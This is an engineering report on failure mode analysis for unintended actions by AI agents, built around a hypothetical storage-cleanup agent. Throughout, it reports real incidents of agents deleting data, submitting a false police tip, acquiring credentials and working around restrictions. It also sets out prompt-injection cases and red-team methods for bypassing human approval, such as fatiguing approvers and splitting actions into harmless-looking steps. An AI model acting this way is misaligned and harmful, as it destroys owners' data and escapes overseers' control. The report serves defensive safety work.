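# Failure Mode Analysis for Unintended Actions by AI Agents and Automated Systems

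## What unintended execution is, and the example system

Failure mode analysis is a family of engineering methods for finding out how a system can go wrong before it does. Engineers developed them for missiles, aircraft and power stations, and some now apply them to AI agents. In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out through a tool and returns the result as text, and the model uses that text to choose its next action. Since the tools can delete files, send messages, spend money or publish pages, an agent's mistake can change things outside the conversation, sometimes permanently.

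*Unintended execution* is a failure in which an action takes effect even though the people with authority over it did not want that action on that target at that time.

This definition does not depend on what the model "meant", because nobody can yet read a model's intentions with confidence, whereas the owner of a deleted file can usually say whether she wanted it deleted. Her loss is also the same whether the model misread a request, followed a stranger's instructions or issued a correct command that other software then garbled. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, reserves "unintended behavior" for goal-directed harmful action that arises from harmless inputs, which excludes attacks and slips such as a click in the wrong place. That restriction suits a study of how models go wrong on their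 own, but a company that has lost its data needs to include slips and attacks in its list of failure modes.

An action can also be unintended even if someone approved it. Suppose a manager approves a deletion because the agent's summary named the wrong storage volume. The deletion is still unintended, because she did not want the real target deleted. If she had known the facts and only later regretted approving it, she would have made a bad decision, but the system would have worked correctly. Actions that nobody considered in advance are harder to classify. A workable test is whether the owner would have let the exact command run if they had seen it beforehand. Software cannot check with the owner every time, so designers may use a stricter rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the AI company's coding agent that treats anything the agent chooses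 on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user would have welcomed some of the actions that fail this rule.

### Four cases

The definition covers quite different events. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic had the model inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, but nobody had asked it to submit a tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action.

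In other cases, the agent takes the right action on the wrong target. A user of Anthropic's coding agent typed "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. The user wanted a job deleted, but this one may have belonged to a colleague.

An action can be unintended solely because of its timing. Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced. She might have approved some of those deletions a minute later. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a toy inbox, she said in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Repetition can also make an action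 unintended. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his text messages, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

Finally, an outsider may cause the action. In *prompt injection*, somebody plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result that the agent will read. In a hypothetical case from Anthropic, a file contains an instruction to post the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation", and the agent does so. The user asked only for work that involved reading the file.

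### The storage agent

In this invented example, a company's cloud account holds many storage volumes, the virtual disks where programs keep their data. The company keeps paying for volumes after the projects that used them end, so it runs a maintenance agent to find and delete unused ones. The agent has four tools: *list volumes*, *read logs*, *delete volume* and *send message*. Each deletion request must pass an *action gate*, a check by a rule, model or person, before it runs. The agent also holds a credential, a secret string that the cloud provider's interface accepts as proof of permission. The company keeps backups. The agent's workload of 10,000 tasks a year is illustrative.

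At that workload, even unlikely failures can happen regularly. Suppose each task has a one in a thousand chance of ending in an unwanted deletion, independently of the others. The company should then expect ten such deletions a year. A trial of 100 tasks would have no unwanted deletions with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, so the company would learn very little from a clean trial.

A real incident much like this one occurred in April 2026 at Railway, a cloud hosting company. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the company, reports that a customer's coding agent found a Railway credential on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume that held live business data. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had told it to delete anything. The credential covered the customer's entire account.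 Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, although the web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

Accounts of the backups differ. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway stored them inside the volume itself, so one command wiped both. Abdelwahab writes that the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies. The customer, PocketOS, got its data back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Incident Database also reports the agent's explanation that it had guessed a deletion in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, would not affect production. That explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model produced it afterward. The evidence for the credential's reach and the immediate deletion is stronger, since Railway itself describes both.

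### The action path

An instruction to the storage agent passes through six stages before a volume disappears. Together they form the *action path*.

| Stage | What happens | What passes to the next stage | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | An engineer or a timer issues a task | Text | A person or ordinary software |
| Interpretation | The model reads the task, its standing rules and earlier tool results, and selects a next step | Text naming a tool and its arguments | The language model |
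| Tool call | The harness, the program that runs the agent, turns that text into a structured request | A function name and a volume identifier | Ordinary software |
| Permission check | The action gate compares the request with its criteria | The request, if the gate allows it | A rule, a second model or a person |
| Execution | The harness attaches the credential and contacts the provider, whose interface verifies it | An authenticated command | Ordinary software |
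| Effect | The provider removes the volume | A status message, which goes back to the model | Ordinary software |

The model outputs text, and the storage volume changes only when other programs act on that text. Those programs receive much less information than the model does. The request that reaches the provider contains an identifier and a valid credential, but not the engineer's wording or the model's reasons. Railway's interface handled the agent's command exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script.

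The path is also a loop, because log entries and status messages re-enter at the interpretation stage. A stale log can therefore mislead the model about which volumes are in use, and planted text can enter the same way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a loop can fail even when each output looks plausible, for instance because the agent retries without limit or skips a validation step.

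The ordinary software that carries out a model's commands deserves as much suspicion as the model. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens to a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, after a model emits it. The command goes through five handovers between the model and the target program: the harness packs it, a wrapper passes it on, the shell parses it, the operating system forwards it and the program parses it again. Any of these can alter the text. One common alteration strips quotation marks, so that a command to print the word "test" arrives as a command to print a variable called test.

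The main sample contained 47,828 commands that the agents of six developers at one company issued on Windows machines. Among calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text, the command tool of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) altered 12.0 percent. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7 percent of cases. The 12 percent figure covers only these vulnerable kinds of call and comes from a Unix-style shell running on Windows, so it does not apply to agents in general. Methods that judged failures from the agent's transcript attributed 95.1 percent of them to the model, although the software path had caused more than half. This finding probably applies more widely, and it implies that an analyst who reads only transcripts will blame the model for many faults that lie in the software path.

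In that study, "intent" means the command as the model emitted it, which is narrower than what the responsible people wanted. A command to delete the wrong volume passes Yang and colleagues' test if it is delivered unaltered, but it is still unintended execution. In the storage agent, most of these alterations can arise only if the delete tool assembles a shell command rather than passing the identifier directly to the provider's interface.

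### Failure modes, causes, effects, hazards and barriers

A *failure mode* is the way a part or step fails. A *cause* is why it fails that way, and an *effect* is what follows. Suppose the storage agent's model puts the identifier of a live customer database into a deletion request. The wrong identifier is the failure mode. Its cause might be two volumes with nearly identical names, or a log search that covered too few days. The immediate effect is that the gate receives a well-formed request for the wrong volume. The final effect, if nothing stops the request, is that the database is deleted.

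Published lists of agent errors often mix failure modes with their causes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists passing wrong arguments "due to hallucination or misunderstanding" as the most common failure mode in tool use. The wrong argument is the mode, and hallucination and misunderstanding are two possible causes. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a check on the argument works whatever the cause, while clearer volume names address only one cause.

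Failure modes also arise at particular stages. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) sorts unwanted tool calls into three types. An agent may pick the wrong tool, as when a user asks to request 30 dollars and the agent proposes a transfer that would send money away. It may pick the right tool but fill in the wrong parameters. Or it may settle on one reading of a vague request without asking, then act consistently on it. Comparing the call with the request exposes a wrong tool or wrong parameters. An unjustified reading arises during interpretation and produces a call that looks sensible, so a gate that checks only whether the call is well formed will pass it. The causes can arise even earlier. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to invent plausible values when a request omitted a required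 detail.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any source of risk, and reserves "harm" for the adverse outcome. The narrower sense is more useful for design because a designer can remove a state before anything has gone wrong. In a case reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet. The connection was the hazard, and the loss came when models under test used it to gain unauthorised access to real systems. In the storage agent, a credential that can delete production volumes is a hazard even when the system is running normally.

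A *route* is one distinct way in which unintended execution can come about along the action path, and a *barrier* is anything that stops a route or limits its damage. The storage agent's gate acts before the deletion, its backups act afterwards, and a narrow credential would keep the agent from reaching some volumes. Analysts list routes as well as faulty parts because some routes contain no faulty part. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician accepts it. The resulting action is wrong even though each does roughly what the designers expected.

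### Missing actions and unwanted actions

The storage agent can also fail by leaving an unused volume in place. The company then pays a little more for storage and can delete the volume next month, whereas an unwanted deletion may be permanent. Diagnostic schemes tend to group these two kinds of failure together. *AgentRx* (2026), for example, has a single category for missed steps and unplanned extra steps because both depart from the plan. This is reasonable for repairing a failed run, but a combined error rate is nearly useless for estimating how often the agent destroys live data. An agent could halve that rate by missing fewer deletions while destroying just as many databases as before.

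The remedies also conflict, and separate analyses make that trade-off visible. A gate that refuses every request blocks wanted deletions as well as unwanted ones. Real gates refuse only some requests, but these can include harmless ones. The fast first filter in Anthropic's system, which errs towards refusal, flagged 8.5 percent of harmless calls in the company's own traffic, and a slower second check then cleared most of them.

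Sorting failures by their final effect captures cases where a missing step can lead to an unwanted action. For example, if the agent omits the log check, it may delete a volume in use. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a similar failure, the "termination miss", in which an agent fails to stop after completing its task and takes extra actions. Both failures belong in the analysis of unwanted deletion.

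### Where the methods came from

Three older methods supply most of the technique. Failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from each part, came from American military reliability work in the late 1940s. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces fault trees, which work backward from an unwanted event, to Bell Laboratories in 1962 and says Boeing then developed them into a practical tool. Fault trees were first applied to the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and nuclear engineers later made them central to reactor safety studies. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis in the 2000s. This method examines each command in a control loop. It draws on systems theory and treats accidents as failures of control, which may occur even when every component works.

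The finished analysis of the storage agent must contain a list of routes to an unwanted deletion, the barriers on each route, an argument that those barriers suffice, and evidence for that argument. Engineers call the written argument and its evidence a *safety case*. Touzet and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot replace building scenarios, because it does not aim to search comprehensively for them. An argument about the company's gate and backups covers only the routes that somebody has already found. Pan and colleagues hold that the evidence may stop being valid whenever a prompt, model, tool or permission policy changes, and a company that runs 10,000 tasks a year is likely to change at least one of those within the year.

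## Collecting the known routes from incidents and fault studies

Records of real failures are a better starting point than a blank page because they include events that surprised the people involved. An analyst who starts from scratch tends to list failures she has already imagined. Incident reports, bug reports and the results of deliberate attacks are all useful, but they describe different systems in different words, so the analyst has to sort them, which she can do by stage of the action path.

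For each record, she writes down which action took effect, or nearly did, and what the person with authority wanted instead. She then traces the path from the instruction and stops at the first stage that turned a correct input into a wrong output. In the "cancel my job" case, the user's request was reasonable, and the tool call correctly named the job the model had picked. The error arose during interpretation, when the model treated a similar name as proof of ownership, so she files the case under "wrong target" at that stage. Finally, she looks for the equivalent in her own system. For the storage agent, it is a volume whose name resembles that of the one an engineer asked to delete.

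Many records contain more than one error. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's wrong guess about the environment would have done no harm if its credential had carried narrower permissions. The analyst should enter such a case under both routes, since closing either would have prevented the loss, but count it as one incident.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken during evaluations and internal use. It sorted them into four categories:

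- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for the model

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

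Claude sent the false homicide tip to Philadelphia police through a web form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the incident. The company had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. When instructions only list forbidden actions, the agent can still take any action the list omits. For example, if the storage company wrote rules about deletion but none about the *send message* tool, the agent could still tell customers that their data was gone.

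The remaining categories look like variants of one route, in which a model gets around a limit. The gated data and the URL shorteners are the clearest examples. The software flaw also belongs here if it gave the model access that nobody had granted, as Anthropic's wording suggests.

Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, access stays off until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Monitoring was a weakness in this incident, as Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". Disconnection works for an evaluation, which can often run against a simulated website, but the storage agent cannot do its job without a connection to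 the cloud provider, so its owner needs other barriers.

### Deletions in 2026

The deletion of Summer Yue's inbox in February 2026 shows how an agent can lose an instruction during a run. By her account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary to fit within the model's input limit. The summary left out her instruction to confirm before acting. This is one user's diagnosis, but it would explain why the agent had earlier worked well on the toy inbox, which would not have needed compaction.

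Her case matters for the storage agent because the agent's tests would probably use a small account too. A trial with 20 volumes might never reach the model's input limit, while a real account with thousands of volumes and long logs could reach it on the first day. Compaction could then remove the rule "ask before deleting" if it exists only in the conversation, but it cannot remove the action gate in the example, which sits outside the conversation.

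Anthropic's account of Claude Code's auto mode describes an incident at the company in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code repository. It also mentions an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that attempted to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributed these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model pursued the user's goal by means the user had not authorised.

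These deletions and the one at PocketOS involve three different errors. Yue's agent lost a rule, the agent at Anthropic misunderstood a request, and the agent at PocketOS guessed wrongly about the environment while holding a powerful credential. Better wording might have prevented the deletion of the branches, but it would not have helped Yue, whose wording was already clear.

### Knight Capital, 2012

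Automated systems took unwanted actions long before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a trading function it had stopped using nine years earlier began to run again. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the sequence of events in an October 2013 order.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to trading venues. It still contained an unused function called Power Peg. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer had a working way to stop.

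In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a setting attached to each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody reviewed the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had generated 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and its staff did not act on them.

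The customers' orders were legitimate, and the flag meant what the new code's designers intended except on a machine that still ran the old program. The storage company could have a similar problem if it replaced an older cleanup script with the agent but left the script on a server. If the script deletes any volume labelled "expired", and the agent starts to use that label for volumes that need human review, the script could delete those volumes. An analyst who examines only the model and its tools would not find this route.

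### The table of routes

For several other routes, the evidence comes mainly from tests. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher's planted instruction made Anthropic's coding agent run an attacker's code up to 80 percent of the time. Attackers also target agents outside tests. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that soon after OpenClaw launched, a security audit and related checks found 336 malicious plug-ins in its marketplace.

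Delegation between agents is another route to unintended actions. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, describes a compromised agent that claims a false identity or exaggerates its permissions. If the coordinating agent does not check the claim, it may grant access that no person authorised.

An agent may also obtain credentials that its designers never gave it. NDTV quotes an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 that mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. An analyst therefore has to consider the credentials in the agent's configuration and any others it could find.

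The table arranges ten routes by the stage at which the first error arises. The storage examples are hypothetical.

| Stage | Route | In the storage agent | Documented case | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Delegation to another agent | A planning agent falsely tells the storage agent that a deletion has approval | Agents that exaggerate their permissions, described by Microsoft | Attack category; no accidental case found |
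| Interpretation | Misread instruction | The model reads "old volumes" as all volumes created before this year | Deletion of remote git branches at Anthropic | Incident |
| Interpretation | Wrong environment or target | The model mistakes a production volume for a test copy | "Cancel my job", where the agent chose a job by its similar name | Attempted action |
| Interpretation | Planted instruction | A log entry contains an instruction to delete a volume | The web page attack reported by Constantin | Test |
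| Tool call | Malformed call | Software shortens an identifier, which then matches another volume | Shell commands altered after the model emitted them, in Yang and colleagues' study | Records of real use |
| Tool call | Repeated call | The harness retries "delete the oldest volume" and removes a second one | OpenClaw's 500 unwanted messages | Incident |
| Permission check | Invented or stale approval | The agent reuses last month's approval for a volume that is now back in use | None found | None |
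| Permission check | Working around a restriction | The gate refuses a deletion, and the agent finds another way to perform it | Access to gated data, reported by Anthropic | Incident |
| Execution | Excess credential | A credential for cleaning up test volumes also covers production | PocketOS | Incident |
| Execution | Dormant or scheduled code | An old cleanup script responds to a label that now has a different meaning | Knight Capital | Incident without AI; no agent case found |

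The entry for approvals is empty. A matching case would involve an agent that claimed a person had approved an action when nobody had, or that relied on an approval after the facts had changed. The incident with Yue's inbox comes close, but her agent lost the requirement for approval and, as far as her account shows, did not invent an approval.

The absence of a public case is weak evidence that the route is rare. Microsoft's red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. It wore approvers down with repeated requests, exploited systems that let the model decide whether to ask a person, and split harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless. With some of these methods, a person really does give approval, so the log looks normal and a company might never classify the event as an approval failure.

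### What the fault studies count

Incident reports usually describe the outcome in detail and the technical cause only briefly. Bug reports often do the opposite, because a developer has to find the cause to fix the bug. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) used bug reports to study 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. Each project was written mainly in Python and had more than 1,000 GitHub stars and at least 30 reported issues.

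The researchers collected closed issues and accepted code changes, then used a language model to filter out items that did not concern bugs, which left 13,602. They drew a random sample of 385 that kept each kind of project's share of the full collection, and read every sampled item by hand. Frameworks for building agents accounted for 234 of the faults and finished applications for only 37.

The study grouped the faults into 34 types within 14 broader categories. The largest category, with 72 faults, concerned software dependencies and installation. Another 59 faults arose when software misinterpreted input such as a model's output or a file. Only 11 involved calling tools. The most common root cause was a mismatch between the data format one component produced and the format the next one expected.

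Most of these faults stop an agent from working. In Shah and colleagues' descriptions, two of the 14 categories clearly include unwanted actions. One covers the connection to the language model, and includes a mismatch with the model provider's streaming interface that caused redundant tool calls in the agno framework. The other covers the agent's life cycle, and includes faults that made agents repeat work or kept them from stopping. Both categories support the "repeated call" route with specific causes, which are missing from the accounts of OpenClaw's 500 messages.

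A third category, failure handling, could contribute indirectly. One fault in the MindsDB project hid errors that occurred during a deletion. A similar fault in the storage agent could lead the model to treat a failed deletion as successful and base later decisions on an incorrect inventory.

The observable symptoms show the same pattern. The researchers recorded "agent behaviour anomalies" in 24 cases, or 6.8 percent of the listed symptoms, and even these include agents that lost track of a conversation or broke their assigned role without changing anything outside the conversation. The published counts add up to 370 fault types, 352 symptoms and 361 root causes instead of 385 each, so small differences between categories should carry little weight.

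*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied the behaviour of running systems instead of bug reports. It examined more than 200 task records, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from seven multi-agent systems. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. Problems with the specification of the task or roles made up 41.8 percent of the recorded failures, poor coordination between agents 36.9 percent and inadequate checking of the result 21.3 percent. Repeating a step was the most common single mode, at 17.1 percent. A mismatch between an agent's stated reasoning and its action accounted for 14.0 percent.

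MAST defines failure as not achieving the task's objective, which makes it hard to use for unintended execution. If one of these systems had written the requested program but also deleted an unrelated folder, it would have achieved its objective, and the deletion would not have counted as a failure. None of the 14 modes is defined by an unwanted effect on the outside world.

Seven of the modes could still lead to an unwanted deletion if the agent had a delete tool. The agent might disobey the task specification, repeat a step, lose the conversation history, fail to recognise when to stop, guess instead of asking for clarification, drift from the task or act against its own reasoning. These seven modes account for about 74 percent of the failures in the study. They appeared mostly in programming and mathematics tasks where they could do little damage, so the figure does not measure how often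 agents take unwanted actions.

When three annotators first applied a draft of Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy to the same five records, their agreement was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team rewrote, merged and split the definitions, agreement rose to 0.88. The storage company should have two people sort its incidents independently before it trusts the totals for each route. If they disagree, the definitions probably need revising.

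Microsoft published the first version of its list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. It came from a failure mode and effects analysis of existing systems and ones the company expected to appear. Microsoft's red team catalogued failures in the company's own agents, then refined the list with other teams and outside practitioners. Microsoft separated security failures, such as an attacker altering what the system is trying to do, from safety failures that harm users or society. It also distinguished failures unique to agents from older problems, such as invented facts, that become more serious when a model can act.

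In June 2026 the red team added seven categories, drawing on a further year of attacks on agents in use:

- compromised plug-ins, tool descriptions or other outside components
- instructions that redirect an agent's goal while appearing to serve its task
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- instructions hidden in images or on screens
- misleading material placed early in a session to influence later steps
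- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the system's internal details

Six of these can end with an agent taking an action that its owner did not want. The exception is disclosure, which mainly gives an attacker information for a later attempt. The proportion is far higher than in Shah and colleagues' study, but all six categories describe an adversary who manipulates the system, so none would cover an agent that deletes the wrong volume because two volumes have similar names.

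### Biases in the list

Companies have good reasons not to publish their failures, and they can publish only those they find. Even a large search can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents but omitted a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and the company found a fourth incident after it noticed the omission. Few organisations search their records on that scale. Unwanted deletions are also easier to notice than many other actions, because somebody eventually looks for the missing data, while a message sent to the wrong person may leave no such gap.

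Most lists also lack a count of total use. Five reported unwanted deletions could be a terrible record if the agent performed 100 deletions, or an excellent one if it performed ten million. Even when a total exists, the choice of total can change the rate enormously. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because the wider search included many transcripts in which such an incident was much less likely. To calculate a rate for its storage agent, a company should divide unwanted deletions by attempted deletions and leave out tasks in which the agent only read logs.

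Published rates for specific routes are rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives two from the company's monitoring. The monitoring found that agents circumvented restrictions and granted excessive permissions to subordinate agents, each in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (individual model responses). If each of the storage agent's 10,000 yearly tasks took 20 completions, an illustrative number, a rate just under that limit would produce almost 20 circumventions a year. The real number could be much lower, since the source gives only an upper limit. It could also be higher if the monitoring missed cases or if the storage agent met restrictions more often than the agents in Anthropic's sample.

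The people who compile a list also shape its categories. Red teams, for example, find attacks because they look for them. Microsoft reports that its red team bypassed human approval at "very high frequency", but the team members were skilled attackers trying to do so, and the company's summary omits the number of attempts. The storage company therefore can't use this result to estimate how often an ordinary approver will overlook a wrong identifier.

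Shah and colleagues' sample contains only closed issues and accepted changes, so it favours faults that a developer could reproduce and repair. In their survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8 percent said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, but this offers limited reassurance because the researchers recruited some respondents from the leading contributors to the same projects. Respondents also suggested adding failures of meaning and of coordination between agents. Failures of meaning are especially likely to be missing from a bug tracker. If a model sends a valid command to delete the wrong volume, every program involved may work correctly, and a developer who investigates may find no code to fix.

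## Working forward from each part: failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the analyst's own system rather than from incident records of other people's systems, so it can find failures that nobody has reported.

### The procedure and the worksheet

A small team usually does the work, because nobody knows the model, the harness, the cloud account and the approval process equally well. The team proceeds in this order:

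1. List the parts of the system and write down what each is supposed to do.
2. Ask how each function could fail. It might not happen at all, or it might happen late, twice, incorrectly or to the wrong object.
3. Trace the local effect on the next part, then the final effect on the people who depend on the system.
4. Name the likely causes and the barriers that already exist.
5. Rate each failure mode to decide which ones need attention first.
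6. Choose actions, and give each one an owner and a deadline.
7. Check that the actions worked, and rate again.

The car industry's current handbook, which American and German industry bodies published jointly in 2019, follows much the same order. PTC, an engineering software company, lists its stages as planning, structure analysis, functional analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. The optimisation stage in VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) includes responsibilities, deadlines and confirmation that each action was effective, which a team can easily skip once it has the ratings.

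Here is part of a worksheet for the storage agent. All its entries are hypothetical.

| Part and function | Failure mode | Likely cause | Local effect | Final effect | Existing barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: picks out unused volumes | Volume label read wrongly | Two volumes have nearly identical names | The deletion request names a live volume | The company loses production data | Approver sees the volume's name and recent activity; backups |
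| *Read logs* tool: shows when a volume was last in use | Log search covers too few days | The default search covers one week | A volume with monthly use looks unused | The company loses its month-end accounts | Backups |
| Harness: sends each request once | Delete call sent twice after a timeout | The provider's reply goes missing and the harness retries | The second call fails because the volume has gone | The agent reports a failed deletion and an engineer investigates for nothing | Provider's error message |
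| Action gate: passes only approved requests | Approval applied to a changed request | The gate files approvals by task number, not by volume | A command that nobody reviewed goes through | The company loses production data | Backups |
| *Send message* tool: warns the volume's owner | Warning goes to a former owner | The ownership record is out of date | Nobody objects to the deletion | A team loses a volume it still wanted | Backups |
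| Backup job: keeps a copy that engineers can restore | Job stops unnoticed | A password expires | No recent copy exists | None, unless somebody needs to restore a volume | Monthly status report |

The duplicate call is merely a nuisance here because the delete tool takes a volume identifier. A retry of "delete the oldest volume", as in the table of routes, would be far worse because it could delete a second volume. A team therefore has to trace effects through its own design rather than copy them from another company's worksheet.

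The approval failure could begin when an engineer approves the deletion of one volume. Before the command runs, the agent finds that the volume is in use and substitutes another, but keeps the same task number. The gate finds an approval under that number and lets the command through. The collected incidents contained no documented case of this sequence, but the team identifies it just by asking how the gate could fail.

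### Three ratings and their product

Traditionally, the team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes severity as how serious the resulting harm could ultimately be, occurrence as how likely the failure is, and detection as how likely somebody is to notice it. The detection scale is reversed, so a 10 means that the failure would almost certainly go unnoticed. Multiplying the three ratings gives the *risk priority number*, or RPN, which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

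These illustrative ratings assume that backups do not limit the damage from a deletion:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log search covers too few days | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Warning goes to a former owner | 7 | 5 | 5 | 175 |
| Approval applied to a changed request | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Delete call sent twice after a timeout | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Backup job stops unnoticed | 2 | 4 | 9 | 72 |
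| Volume label read wrongly | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

If the company extends the log search from a week to three months, the team might lower that occurrence rating from 4 to 2, which would halve the RPN to 108. The severity would stay at 9, because a wrong deletion would do as much damage as before.

The bottom of the table shows what is wrong with the RPN. Losing production data through a misread label scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while a false alarm scores 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. A company that worked down the list would deal with the data loss last, after the false alarm.

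However, the ratings only put outcomes in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team had numbered its top severity step 14 instead of 10, the order would be the same, but the misread label would score 84 and rank above the false alarm. Occurrence scales have uneven steps too. In Shebl and colleagues' hospital study, a 5 meant once every six months, an 8 once a month and a 9 once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore multiplies the frequency by six, while the single step from 8 to 9 multiplies it by about nine.

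Shebl and colleagues also report objections by Bowles, who examined the RPN in engineering. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. Many can be produced by several combinations of ratings. For example, 24 combinations produce an RPN of 60, some for trivial failures and some for catastrophic ones. Small disagreements about a rating can also change the RPN by very different amounts. One extra point of severity adds 64 to an RPN of 3 × 8 × 8 but only 24 to an RPN of 8 × 3 × 8, although both start at 192.

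Multiplication does make sense for real quantities. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which works if the company measures severity in money or hours. Suppose that a misread label destroys production data once every ten years at a cost of $500,000, and that 20 false alarms a year cost $200 each. The expected annual costs are $50,000 and $4,000, the reverse of the RPN's order. A company may struggle to estimate the expected cost of the destroyed data, but that estimate would have a clear meaning.

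### Action priority

The car industry knew about the problem well before it changed the method. In the fourth edition of the industry's FMEA manual, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008), a trade body, suggested that companies not use the RPN as their main measure of risk, and advised against acting only when the RPN exceeded a fixed threshold. Companies also had a partial safeguard in the earlier approach, which, according to Quality Digest (2020), required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

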